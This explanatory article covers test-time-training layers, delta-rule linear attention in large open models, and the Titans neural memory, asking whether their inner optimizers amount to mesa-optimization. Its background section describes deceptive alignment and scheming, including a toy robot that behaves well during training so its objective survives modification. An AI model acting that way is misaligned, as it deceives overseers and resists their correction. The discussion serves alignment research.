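# Test-time-training layers and learned memory modules as explicit inner optimizers

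## Background: learning inside a model, and what it means to have a goal

A test-time-training (TTT) layer is a part of a neural network that contains a small model and keeps training it while the network processes input. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed the design as a better form of memory for language models. Titans, an architecture from researchers at Google, has a "neural memory" that works on the same principle. In both designs, part of the network continues to learn after ordinary training has ended, using whatever text each user supplies.

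AI safety researchers were already worried about learning inside learned models. In 2019, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimization in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. It describes the case where training produces a model that itself runs an optimization process, possibly toward an objective nobody chose. A TTT layer explicitly runs an optimization process, but whether it is an example of what they feared depends on how one defines optimizing and having a goal.

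### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Microsoft's introductory course page *Optimize models by using gradient descent* uses the example of a straight line through decades of temperature records. The line has two weights, a slope and an intercept, while a large language model has billions. A loss is a formula that turns the model's errors on some data into a single number, and training means changing the weights to reduce this number.

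Gradient descent does this in small steps. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Moving every weight a short way in the opposite direction therefore lowers the loss:

w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

Here L is the loss, ∇L its gradient, and η the learning rate, which scales the step. Suppose a model with one weight w predicts the number wx, and its only data point is x = 2, with correct answer 6. At w = 1 the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is −16, so a step with η = 0.1 moves w to 2.6. The prediction is now 5.2 and the squared error 0.64. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the error is zero.

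In self-supervised learning, the correct answers used for training come from the data itself. The training procedure hides part of each example and has the model predict it from the rest. Language models learn this way from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually follows. Researchers often report how well a model predicts text as perplexity, where lower is better.

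### Two ways of remembering a text

To predict the next token, a model needs some record of the earlier ones. A recurrent network keeps that record in a hidden state, a fixed-size block of numbers that it updates at every token. The computation per token stays the same as the text grows, but the network has to store what it keeps from ten thousand tokens in the same space it used for ten.

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, use attention instead. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a key, a value and a query, and stores the key and value in a cache. It then compares the current token's query with every key in the cache, and a function called the softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. The layer outputs the weighted average of the values, in which a value counts for more the better its key matches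 the query. Nothing drops out of the cache, but the cache grows with the text, and so does the work for each new token.

Sun and colleagues found that the perplexity of Mamba, a modern recurrent network, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens of context, while a Transformer's kept falling up to 32,000. They attributed this to the difficulty of compressing so much text into a fixed-size state.

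Linear attention is a compromise between the two. It removes the softmax, so the output for a query q becomes (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q, where kᵢ and vᵢ are the keys and values so far. The sum in brackets is a matrix of fixed size, and each new token adds one product to it.

A TTT layer's hidden state also has a fixed size, but it consists of the weights of a small model, and the layer updates them at each token with a step of gradient descent on a self-supervised loss. This loss usually trains the small model to produce the token's value from its key, which is why it is called the key-value binding loss. If the key were 2 and the value 6, the update could be the step worked out above.

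A network with such layers learns at two levels. The inner loop applies gradient updates to the weights of the small model, called the fast weights. The outer loop is ordinary training, which adjusts all the other weights, called the slow weights, to predict the next token. The slow weights include the matrices that produce the keys, values and queries, so the outer loop also shapes what the inner loop learns. After training, the slow weights are frozen, but the inner loop continues to run, starting afresh with each new text.

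Claims about what the inner loop minimizes, what the outer loop selects and what the whole network does are easy to confuse. Each needs separate evidence, because a network can use its memory in ways that aren't specified in the loss that trains the memory.

### Optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities (such as outputs, plans or policies) for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its effects. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the searching. This example comes from Filan's essay *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits it to Abram Demski. The essay also considers Filan's liver, which contributes a good deal to Filan's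 bank balance. Hardly any change to the liver would raise that balance, yet it would be odd to call the liver an optimizer of income. Filan does count gradient ascent (gradient descent with the sign reversed) as an optimizer, because one can tell from the algorithm that each iteration improves the objective a little.

In machine learning, the training procedure is an optimizer because it searches through settings of the weights. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and they call the criterion it uses to select models the base objective. If the resulting model is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", the opposite of "meta"), and the objective of its internal search is the mesa-objective. On their account, the mesa-objective is whatever objective training happened to find that gave good performance, and programmers do not specify it directly.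 They add that the mesa-optimizer is the network itself, running a certain kind of algorithm, and not a smaller agent inside it.

A system's behavioral objective is the objective an observer would infer from what the system does. Everything has one, if only trivially, since even a bottle cap perfectly meets the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Having a behavioral objective therefore does not prove that a system has a mesa-objective.

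Hubinger and colleagues use a hypothetical agent trained to find the door in a maze to show how the base objective and mesa-objective can differ. All the doors in training are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and training does not favor one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may skillfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

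*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the same effect in real trained agents. One agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. When tested in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. In another game, the reward was a coin that was always at the far right of the level during training. The agent learned to run right and often skipped the coin when it was placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this problem. These findings concern behavioral objectives and don't show that the agents search internally, because an agent with only a fixed habit of heading for yellow would behave the same way in the maze test.

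### Deceptive alignment and training gaming

Hubinger and colleagues most feared a mesa-optimizer that does well in training for the wrong reason. If its objective extends over the future, it has worked out what training rewards, and it expects the threat of modification to end at some point, it has a reason to act as if it shared the base objective until then. They call this deceptive alignment. In their toy example, a robot whose objective is to reach corner B faces two training episodes that reward reaching corner A, followed by three episodes after training. If it goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its objective and reaches B three times. Deceptive alignment would be hard to detect because a deceptively aligned model would also perform well in training.

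This fear centers on training gaming, which means behaving well in training in order to influence what training does to the model. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the term more broadly, for any model that understands its training process and aims at reward within the current episode, even if it simply wants the reward. Carlsmith reserves "schemers" for models that do this to gain power later for themselves or other AIs. The robot in the toy example is closest to the "goal-guarding" kind of schemer, which tries to stop training from changing its goals. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment seen in current models as increasingly like "fitness-seeking", a motivation centered on performing well in training and evaluations, and considers it safer in many ways than classic scheming.

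### What a goal about the world is

All of these worries concern models whose outputs depend on what the outputs will lead to. A system can be an optimizer without this property, because the definition requires only a search and an explicit objective, which could be any scoring rule. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure that we can expect it to have coherent objectives, but they concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

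We therefore need a second notion, a *goal about the world*, which is a tendency to choose outputs because of the later events they cause. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to test whether a system chooses its outputs for this reason. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions had different effects, given a chance to learn of the change. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, since it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

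A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature by switching the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, and the room would get colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt when its actions have a different effect, it has no goal about the world by itself. Kenton and colleagues point out that its designers would have built it differently had they known of the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, and counts as having a goal. They say much the same of most agents trained by reinforcement learning, where the frozen policy doesn't adapt but the policy together with its training does. We therefore have to decide what the system includes before asking what goals it has.

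The thermostat isn't an optimizer in the 2019 sense either, because it never compares options. In *Selection vs Control*, a reply to the 2019 definition, Demski doubts that this exclusion is obviously right. The reply separates selection, which tries many candidates and keeps the best, from control, which has only one run and must adjust its actions along the way. A controller can be powerful and badly misaligned without any internal search.

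A routine that fits a line to past wheat prices by gradient descent is an optimizer, because it searches through possible lines using an explicit score. That score measures only how poorly a line fits prices that already exist. Publishing the resulting line might move the market, perhaps substantially, but this effect plays no part in selecting the line, since the same past prices would produce the same line even if the market responded in the opposite way.

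A chess program has both properties. It follows each candidate move through the likely replies and picks the move that leads to the positions it rates highest. If we give it new rules under which the same move has different consequences, it will choose differently. This is a goal about the world, though only a very small part of it. The search doesn't cover whether anyone will retrain the program or switch it off.

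*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by supposing that the system pursues a given objective than by guessing at random. A mouse that can go left or right, and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, scores 0.19, compared with 0.69 for a mouse that always goes toward it. The paper proves that the score is zero for any objective that the system's decisions cannot affect. The line-fitting routine therefore scores zero for objectives about tomorrow's weather, but it can score high for the objective of a small misfit, because the misfit depends on the line it picks. A high score shows a goal about the world only if the objective concerns later events outside the calculation.

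The inner loop of a TTT layer minimizes a loss similar to the line-fitting routine's, but it runs inside a large trained network that writes text and may act on what its memory holds. The loop might make the old worry concrete, because an explicit search now runs inside a trained model by design. Or it might be as harmless as fitting a line to old temperatures, because its loss rewards only the reconstruction of values from keys.

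## How a test-time-training layer learns while it reads

In the layer that Sun and colleagues designed, every incoming token sets off one small round of training. Write xₜ for the vector that represents the t-th token, f for the small model inside the layer, and W for that model's weights (the fast weights). The layer first multiplies xₜ by three matrices of slow weights to get a key, a value and a query:

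kₜ = θ_K xₜ,  vₜ = θ_V xₜ,  qₜ = θ_Q xₜ

Next, the layer runs the key through f and computes the squared error between the result and the value:

ℓ(W; xₜ) = ‖f(kₜ; W) − vₜ‖²

It then takes one step of gradient descent to reduce this error, with step size η:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Finally, it runs the query through the updated model, which gives the layer's output:

zₜ = f(qₜ; Wₜ)

When a later query points in nearly the same direction as an earlier key, f tends to return something close to that key's value. As a greatly simplified example, if the opening of a novel gives a character's profession, the layer can store the profession under a key that stands for the character, and a query formed many pages later can retrieve it.

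The inner loss applies only to f(kₜ; W), a prediction that the layer uses to update W and then discards. Only the outer loop evaluates the output zₜ, and it does so indirectly, through the whole network's next-token predictions.

To train the θ matrices, the outer loop must compute how a small change in, for example, θ_K would alter the inner gradient steps and, through them, the later outputs. This requires taking gradients of gradients, a technique already used in meta-learning, where one learning process trains another. Because each inner gradient step consists of differentiable operations, a network with TTT layers can be trained on the same data and with the same next-token objective as any other language model.

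Sun and colleagues also checked that the inner steps reduce the inner loss, using the first three TTT layers of a 125-million-parameter network on test sequences of 2,048 tokens. On average, one step lowered the loss on the current token, though never to zero, and the gap between the current weights and the starting weights widened as the sequence went on. This does not establish that lowering the inner loss is what helps the network predict text. Researchers later tested that by reversing the sign of the gradient.

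### One key with two values

The smallest possible layer has f(k; W) = Wk, where W is a single number. Let W start at 0 and let the step size be 1/2. The text contains the key 1 twice, first with the value 2 and later with the value 5.

The gradient of (Wk − v)² is 2(Wk − v)k. At the first token, the layer predicts 0 and the gradient is −4, so a step size of ½ moves W from 0 to 2. At the second token, the layer predicts 2 but the value is 5, so the gradient is −6 and W moves to 5. A query of 1 now returns 5 because the second update overwrote the first value. This procedure is online gradient descent, which computes each gradient at the latest weights.

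Batch gradient descent computes both gradients at the starting weights instead. With W = 0, they are −4 and −10, and subtracting half of each gives W = 2 + 5 = 7. The second gradient doesn't reflect the first update, so the layer returns a number that never occurred in the text.

If the two keys don't overlap, both methods give the same result. Suppose keys have two dimensions, and the key (1, 0) comes with the value 2 and the key (0, 1) with the value 5. Both methods end at W = (2, 5), and each key retrieves its own value. Keys usually overlap partly, though, and then both methods make errors. Now let the second key be (0.6, 0.8). Online descent ends at W = (4.28, 3.04), so the second key retrieves exactly 5, but the first retrieves 4.28 instead of 2. Batch descent ends at W = (5, 4), so the keys retrieve 5 and 6.2 instead of 2 and 5. A linear memory cannot avoid this interference in a long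 text, because there are only as many non-overlapping directions as the key has dimensions.

### Linear attention and DeltaNet as special cases

Linear attention also returns 7 in the example, since it stores the past as a running sum of key-value products. Sun and colleagues proved that the two methods always give the same output when the inner model is linear, its weights start at zero, and it learns by batch gradient descent with a step size of 1/2. At zero weights the model predicts zero for every key, so the gradient for token s is −2vₛkₛᵀ, and a step of size 1/2 adds vₛkₛᵀ to the weights. After t tokens the weights are therefore the same sum that linear attention stores, and every query gets the same output. Consistent with the proof, linear attention and its TTT counterpart both reached a perplexity of 15.23 in an experiment.

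Online descent on the same linear model gives a layer that was also known already. Writing out the gradient and using β for 2η, the update becomes

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁(I − β kₜkₜᵀ) + β vₜkₜᵀ

This is the delta rule, which an earlier recurrent layer called DeltaNet uses to update its memory. The term with the minus sign removes a share β of what the memory currently returns for this key, and the last term adds the same share of the new value. In the example β was 1, so the layer removed the old value completely. With β = 1/2, W would have moved halfway to the new value each time, from 0 to 1 and then to 3. DeltaNet is the same as the linear TTT layer with an update after every token, except that it lacks two stabilizing components described below.

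So we can describe the same arithmetic as a memory with an update rule or as a model in training. Sun and colleagues extend the second description to ordinary attention. They prove that it corresponds to the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, an old statistical method that predicts by averaging stored answers according to how similar their inputs are to the new one. This learner "trains" by adding an item to a list, without a gradient step. Under the broadest definition in their paper, then, every Transformer trains a learner at test time, so describing a layer this way is little evidence that it optimizes anything. The layers that matter for mesa-optimization are the narrower class that takes explicit gradient steps.

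### Sixteen tokens at a time

Online descent is slow on modern hardware because the layer must finish updating on one token before it can compute the gradient for the next. Batch descent has no such dependency, so it can compute all the gradients at once. But its weights are never more than one gradient step from where they started, which hurts language modeling.

Sun and colleagues chose mini-batches of 16 tokens because smaller ones gave better perplexity in their tests but ran more slowly. The layer computes all 16 gradients together, using the weights left by the previous mini-batch, then adds them up in order so that each token's output still reflects the tokens before it. In the example above, the layer would return 7 if both tokens were in the same mini-batch and 5 if the second were in the next one.

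A rearrangement of the algebra, which they call the dual form, saves further time. Computed directly, each mini-batch produces 16 separate gradient matrices, which take up a lot of memory and make poor use of chips built for multiplying large matrices. But the layer needs only the 16 outputs and the weights at the end of the mini-batch. In the simplest linear case, where keys and values are just the tokens themselves and X is the matrix of 16 tokens, the final weights are

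W₁₆ = W₀ − 2η(W₀X − X)Xᵀ

and a similar formula gives the outputs. The results are identical to those of the direct computation, and training ran more than five times faster on their hardware.

### Results at small scale

The paper has two versions of the inner model f. In TTT-Linear, f is a single square matrix. In TTT-MLP, it is a two-layer network with a nonlinear function between the layers and a middle layer four times as wide as the input. Both versions add layer normalization, which rescales f's output to a standard size, and a residual connection, which adds the input back. The outer loop also learns the starting weights W₀ and a rule that sets the step size for each token, so some tokens can change the memory a lot while others barely change it.

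To see how much each component contributed, Sun and colleagues started from the layer that equals linear attention and added one component after another, always in networks of 125 million parameters:

| Configuration | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Equivalent of linear attention | 15.23 |
| + learned starting weights | 15.27 |
| + layer normalization and residual connection | 14.05 |
| + mini-batches of 16 instead of one batch of 2,048 | 12.35 |
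| + learned step size | 11.99 |
| + surrounding architecture taken from Mamba | 11.09 |

The change to mini-batches brought the largest gain, 1.70. It also lets the layer compare new values with what it has already stored, instead of just adding them up. Together with the learned step size, it accounts for about half of the total improvement of 4.14. Most of the rest came from the normalization and residual connection inside f and from the Mamba architecture, which mixes neighboring tokens before they reach the layer. These components do not change the learning procedure. Each figure depends on the order in which the components were added. The learned starting weights, for example, look slightly harmful, but the later versions could not train stably without them.

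The larger comparisons used models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. On the Pile, a collection of documents for training language models, TTT-Linear, Mamba and a Transformer performed about equally with 2,000 tokens of context. At 8,000 tokens, both TTT versions clearly beat Mamba for the same amount of training computation. The Transformer still had good perplexity at every model size with 8,000 tokens, but it required more computation. On books, Mamba was slightly ahead of TTT-Linear at 2,000 tokens but behind both TTT versions at 32,000. Both TTT versions kept improving over the full 32,000 tokens, whereas Mamba plateaued.

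TTT-MLP did worse than TTT-Linear in short contexts and better in long ones, which fits the idea that a larger memory helps only when there is enough context to store. It was also slow, because moving the inner network's weights in and out of the chip's memory took more time than the number of arithmetic operations suggested. Sun and colleagues left open whether inner networks of this kind would ever improve results enough to justify the extra time. These results are from 2024, and the recurrent layers used for comparison have since had stronger successors, such as Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet.

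### Fast weights and earlier test-time training

Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut wrote about fast weights in 1987, in a paper on using them to "deblur" old memories. A slow model learns from all the data, while a fast one changes in response to only the most relevant part. In 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed having a slow network produce the changes to the fast weights, an arrangement now called a fast weight programmer. It inspired linear attention and DeltaNet. A fast weight programmer can change the fast weights in any useful way, and its updates need not reduce any stated loss. Sun and colleagues count their networks as a special case, in which each update is an explicit optimization step on a learning problem defined by the text being read.

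The name test-time training comes from separate research on distribution shift, where the data a model is used on differ from its training data. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019), a trained network takes gradient steps on a self-supervised loss for the test input before making its prediction. The standard version took ten steps per input, which made it far slower than ordinary prediction. The paper suggested skipping inputs whose self-supervised loss was already low, about 80% of the test cases, because most of the wrong predictions were among the rest.

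Several older methods also train a model at test time. In local learning, which Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik described in 1992, a model trains on the nearest neighbors of each test input before predicting. In dynamic evaluation, a language model fine-tunes on the text it is predicting.

The 2019 method and the TTT layer both learn from unlabeled input. The 2019 method uses a hand-chosen self-supervised task to adapt a trained model to unfamiliar data. A TTT layer instead uses gradient descent to store a text, and the outer loop learns the projections that define the inner task.

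### Larger chunks and larger memories

Updates every 16 tokens have a practical cost that the dual form reduces but does not remove. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Done Right*, found that existing TTT layers often used less than 5% of a graphics chip's peak computing speed. They explained this with a simple ratio. For a fast-weight matrix of size h × h and a mini-batch of b tokens, the main multiplication performs

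hb / (h + 2b)

arithmetic operations for each byte it moves to or from memory. This is always less than b. With 16 tokens the chip therefore performs fewer than 16 operations per byte, while an Nvidia H100 needs about 290 to run at full speed, so it spends most of its time waiting for data.

Large-chunk test-time training (LaCT) updates the fast weights only once every 2,048 tokens or more, and in one image task only once for a sequence of a million tokens. This raised chip utilization to as much as 70% and made much larger memories practical. Fast weights were 0.1% to 5% of the model's parameters in earlier designs, and are up to 40% in LaCT.

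With chunks this large, the fast weights cannot help with nearby text. For language, the layer processes all queries in a chunk with the weights from the end of the previous chunk, because the updated weights would leak information about tokens the model hasn't predicted yet. The gradient is also a sum over the chunk, which discards the order of its tokens. LaCT therefore adds ordinary attention over a sliding window one chunk long to give access to each recent token, while the fast weights store information from earlier text.

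The inner learning differs from that of Sun and colleagues in three respects. The inner model is a nonlinear network with three weight matrices. The update can use Muon, a method that evens out the gradient so that its few strongest directions do not dominate the step. And the inner loss is a dot product instead of a squared error:

ℓ = −f(k; W)ᵀ v

This loss falls as the prediction aligns with the value and keeps falling as the prediction grows, so it has no minimum. LaCT keeps the weights from growing without limit by rescaling them after every update. If f were linear, the gradient of this loss would be −vkᵀ regardless of what the memory already held, so the example with one key and two values would again give a multiple of 7 before rescaling. With a nonlinear f, the gradient depends on the current weights, but still not on the difference between prediction and value.

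Zhang and colleagues trained language models of 760 million and 3 billion parameters on sequences of 32,768 tokens. LaCT predicted text late in the sequence better than DeltaNet and Gated Linear Attention, a version of linear attention that can forget, and it was better at retrieving specific information from the context. All three models had the same sliding window, but at 3 billion parameters LaCT's memory was 18 times as large as DeltaNet's. With a linear memory the same size as Gated Linear Attention's, LaCT did worse than Gated Linear Attention. It did better only with the larger nonlinear memory and Muon. On language, then, updating in large chunks hurts performance by itself, but it helps overall because it makes a larger and more complex memory practical.

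*Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) builds on the language version of LaCT. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) applies LaCT to images of a scene taken at different times and adds a set of "anchor" weights as a stable reference for the fast weights.

### Delta-rule layers in large open models

The simplest form of the inner loop, with a linear memory and an update at every token, is the most widely adopted. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. Most of its attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement of Gated DeltaNet. The model outperformed a full-attention model trained with the same recipe on every task evaluated. It also needed up to 75% less cache and, with a million tokens of context, generated text up to six times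 as fast.

*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) writes the update of such a layer as a prediction, an error and a correction. The layer first shrinks its old memory by a decay matrix Dₜ, which gives W′ = Wₜ₋₁Dₜ. It then applies the delta rule to what remains:

Wₜ = W′ + βₜ(vₜ − W′kₜ)kₜᵀ

In Gated DeltaNet, Dₜ is one number that fades the whole memory equally. Kimi Delta Attention has a separate number for each key dimension, so some parts of the memory can last while others fade quickly. The correction is exactly one gradient step on the squared error between W′kₜ and vₜ, with step size βₜ/2. Their developers usually call these layers linear attention rather than test-time training, but the equation is the same. Any conclusion about goals in the inner loop of TTT-Linear must therefore also hold for these layers.

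They now make up most of the attention layers in some of the largest open-weight models. Moonshot released the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes it as essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers, and K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps all 69. Alibaba's model card for the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 lists three Gated DeltaNet layers for every gated attention layer. According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), Qwen models have combined the two since Qwen3.5, and an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture still includes Gated DeltaNet. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* reports that Z.ai's 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3-Flash has 34 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 11 of other kinds.

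All of these models are hybrids. Roughly every fourth layer is some form of attention that can look up individual earlier tokens, so the models do not rely on the inner loop alone to remember a text. The delta-rule layers store very little by comparison. According to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), such a layer keeps a fixed-size state and a short window of recent inputs between tokens. The head counts and dimensions on Qwen3.8's model card imply about 2.1 million fast weights per Gated DeltaNet layer. Its 69 such layers hold about 145 million in total, equal to 0.006% of the model's 2.4 trillion parameters.

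## How the Titans memory decides what to store and what to forget

The TTT layers of Sun and colleagues cannot clear their fast weights in the middle of a text, and each update responds only to the current mini-batch. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025; first posted 31 December 2024) keeps this kind of inner loop and adds a momentum term, which carries earlier updates forward, and a forget gate, which shrinks old weights.

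### The update rule

The inner loss is the squared error of the TTT layer, with a small neural network M as the memory:

ℓ(M; xₜ) = ‖M(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

The paper calls the gradient of this loss the token's "surprise". For a linear memory, the gradient is 2(Mkₜ − vₜ)kₜᵀ. Because Titans scales every key to length one, the gradient's size is twice the prediction error. Larger errors therefore produce larger changes to the memory, and a token whose value the memory already returns has a gradient of zero and adds nothing new. The same is true of any TTT layer trained on squared error.

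Behrouz and colleagues worried that after a few large updates the gradient can become very small, so that the memory misses what follows an important moment. Their rule therefore keeps a running total of recent updates, S:

Sₜ = ηₜ Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Here θₜ is the step size, ηₜ is the share of the previous update that carries over, and αₜ is the share of the old weights that the layer removes. Ordinary neural network training often uses the same arithmetic, called momentum and weight decay, but a programmer usually chooses the coefficients. In Titans, slow weights compute all three from the token xₜ, so the outer loop can learn, for example, to set ηₜ near zero where the topic changes.

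The layer reads from M with a query and computes its gradients chunk by chunk, as TTT layers do.

### Two steps with a scalar memory

Suppose M is a single number, and M and S both start at 0. The text contains the key 1 with the value 4 twice in a row, and the coefficients stay at θ = 0.25, η = 0.5 and α = 0.1.

At the first token the memory predicts 0, so the gradient is 2(0 − 4) = −8. This gives S = 0.25 × 8 = 2 and M = 2. At the second token the memory predicts 2 and the gradient is −4. Half of the old S carries over and the new gradient adds 1, so S is again 2. The forget gate reduces the old memory from 2 to 1.8, and M becomes 3.8. Plain gradient descent with the same step size would have reached 3.

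If the same token keeps repeating, M overshoots to 4.52 at the third step and eventually settles at about 3.64. The loss is zero at M = 4, but M settles lower because the gate removes a tenth of the memory at every step. With these coefficients, the value it settles at minimizes (M − 4)² + 0.1M². The inner loop therefore minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on large weights, and the slow weights control the size of that penalty.

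The order of operations also affects what is stored. Titans computes the error before shrinking the old memory, while Gated DeltaNet shrinks the memory first, as Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) point out in *It's All Connected*. Suppose the memory already returns 4 for the key 1, and the same key and value arrive again with no momentum and α = 1, which clears the old memory. Titans computes an error of zero, so it adds nothing and loses the 4 when it clears the memory. Gated DeltaNet would clear the memory first, compute an error of 4 and, with a full-size correction, store the value again.

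### What momentum carries forward

Momentum carries forward updates from earlier tokens but does not itself add information about later ones. *Titans + MIRAS*, a post by Google researchers Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni (2025), describes it more broadly, as a way to capture relevant information that follows a surprising token, even if the later tokens are not surprising themselves. But S is a weighted sum of past gradients, each containing the key and error of its own token. Suppose the two tokens above were part of a larger linear memory, and the next token had a non-overlapping key that the memory already answered correctly. The new gradient would be zero, but half of the old S would remain and move the answer to the first key from 3.8 to 4.42, strengthening only the old association. The later token benefits only if the slow weights also raise θₜ, or if its vector already contains information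 about its neighbors.

An independent experiment fits this reading. Waide and Lieck (2026), in *Decision Titan*, trained small networks with a Titans memory to receive a series of instructions, wait, and then repeat them. With a wait of about 50 steps, every run with momentum learned the task and no run without momentum did. With a wait of about 100 steps, the success rate was 40% with momentum and 0% without.

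In each successful run with momentum, exactly one of the memory's parallel copies kept η high, at around 0.95. In one such run α was about 0.3, so after 21 chunks the weights would retain only 0.06% of a change made in the first chunk. At η = 0.95, however, S would still contain about 34% of the original gradient and would keep adding it to the weights. The layer was apparently using S as a store. Two runs without momentum also succeeded after longer training, and both had learned a much lower α of about 0.05. The layer can therefore preserve old information through either momentum or a low α, and training found the momentum solution more easily in these runs.

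Waide and Lieck also suggest why training sometimes failed. Their procedure passes no gradients from one chunk back to an earlier one, so the outer loop gets no direct signal that something should have been stored earlier. They think the network first has to find a usable trace in the memory by chance. Success came suddenly after a long period of guessing, and sooner with more parallel copies, as one would expect if this step depended on chance.

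### Three ways to combine the memory with attention

Titans uses attention for recent tokens and the neural memory for older ones. The paper presents three arrangements:

- **Memory as a context (MAC).** The network divides the text into segments. It uses each new segment to query the memory, places the retrieved vectors in front of the segment, and applies attention to both together. The output of attention then updates the memory, so attention affects what the memory stores as well as how the network uses it.
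- **Memory as a gate (MAG).** Attention over a sliding window and the neural memory process the same input side by side, and a gate combines their outputs.
- **Memory as a layer (MAL).** The input passes through the memory first and sliding-window attention second. Most earlier hybrids of recurrent layers and attention also stack the two.

The paper also tests the memory without any attention. All these versions place a few "persistent memory" tokens at the start of the input. The outer loop learns these vectors, which then stay the same for every text when the model is in use. Behrouz and colleagues intend them to hold knowledge about the task. Attention also tends to put too much weight on the first tokens of a sequence, and having persistent tokens there makes this less harmful.

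### Long-context results

The original models were small, with 170 to 760 million parameters, and were trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens. At 760 million parameters, the memory alone reached a perplexity of 20.04 on Wikipedia text, compared with 21.18 for Gated DeltaNet, 24.17 for a TTT layer and 25.21 for a Transformer. The MAG version reached 18.61.

The differences were much larger in needle-in-a-haystack tests, where a model must retrieve one item from a long distracting text. In the hardest of three versions, with 16,000 tokens, the TTT layer and DeltaNet never found the item. The Titans memory used by itself found it 80.6% of the time, and MAC found it 95.2% of the time. The paper's table of these results does not give the models' sizes.

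BABILong, a harder benchmark, requires models to combine facts scattered through a very long document. A small MAC model outperformed GPT-4 on it. It also outperformed a Llama model with retrieval, which had 8 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as the MAC model. But Behrouz and colleagues had fine-tuned their model for this benchmark, while GPT-4 was a general model that had not been fine-tuned for it. The result shows that a small specialized network can keep track of facts across a very long document, but it is little evidence of how the network would compare on other tasks.

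In the preprint's abstract, Behrouz and colleagues stated that Titans scales effectively to more than 2 million tokens and is more effective than Transformers. They dropped both statements from the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS in 2025, which mentions only larger contexts and effectiveness compared to baselines. In *ATLAS*, Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025) later trained a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the memory, which again had lower perplexity than Gated DeltaNet (15.60 against 16.42). They also found that Titans' accuracy on BABILong dropped at 10 million tokens.

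To see which parts mattered, Behrouz and colleagues changed one component of the memory at a time:

| Version | Perplexity | Long-context accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory, no attention | 27.01 | 92.68 |
| Linear instead of deep memory | 28.49 | 85.34 |
| No forget gate | 29.04 | 85.60 |
| No momentum | 28.98 | 87.12 |
| No short convolution | 28.73 | 90.28 |
| No persistent tokens | 27.63 | 92.49 |

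The forget gate and momentum both help, especially in long texts. The short convolution also helps. It mixes each token's key, value and query with those of its neighbors before they reach the memory, and removing it raised perplexity almost as much as removing momentum. Some of the gain comes from components outside the learning rule, as with the TTT layers.

*Titan-Llama* (Pan and Behrouz, 2026) added the memory to an existing Llama model with 1 billion parameters, restricted attention in the first four layers to short segments, and trained only the added memories and their connections. On inputs of 32,000 tokens, twice the length of the longest training sequence, the model found a hidden pass-key every time, a number 88% of the time and a long random identifier 48% of the time. The original model with full attention scored 100%, 100% and 83%. Exact recall of long strings suffered most,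 as one would expect from a memory of fixed size.

### The independent reimplementation

Google released no code with the paper. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built their own version for *Titans Revisited* and found that the original paper left important choices unspecified, such as whether predictions should use all chunks or only the last, whether MAC blocks can be stacked, and how many attention heads they have.

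The tests supported the claim that the memory adds something to attention. In film recommendation, the memory raised the mean reciprocal rank, a score for how near the top of the list the right film appears, from 0.34 to 0.44. BERT4Rec, a standard recommendation model, scored slightly higher at 0.45. In filling in hidden words in news articles, accuracy was 5.5% with the memory, 5.2% without it and 5.6% for an ordinary Transformer. All three models had learned so little on this task that the differences between them are weak evidence.

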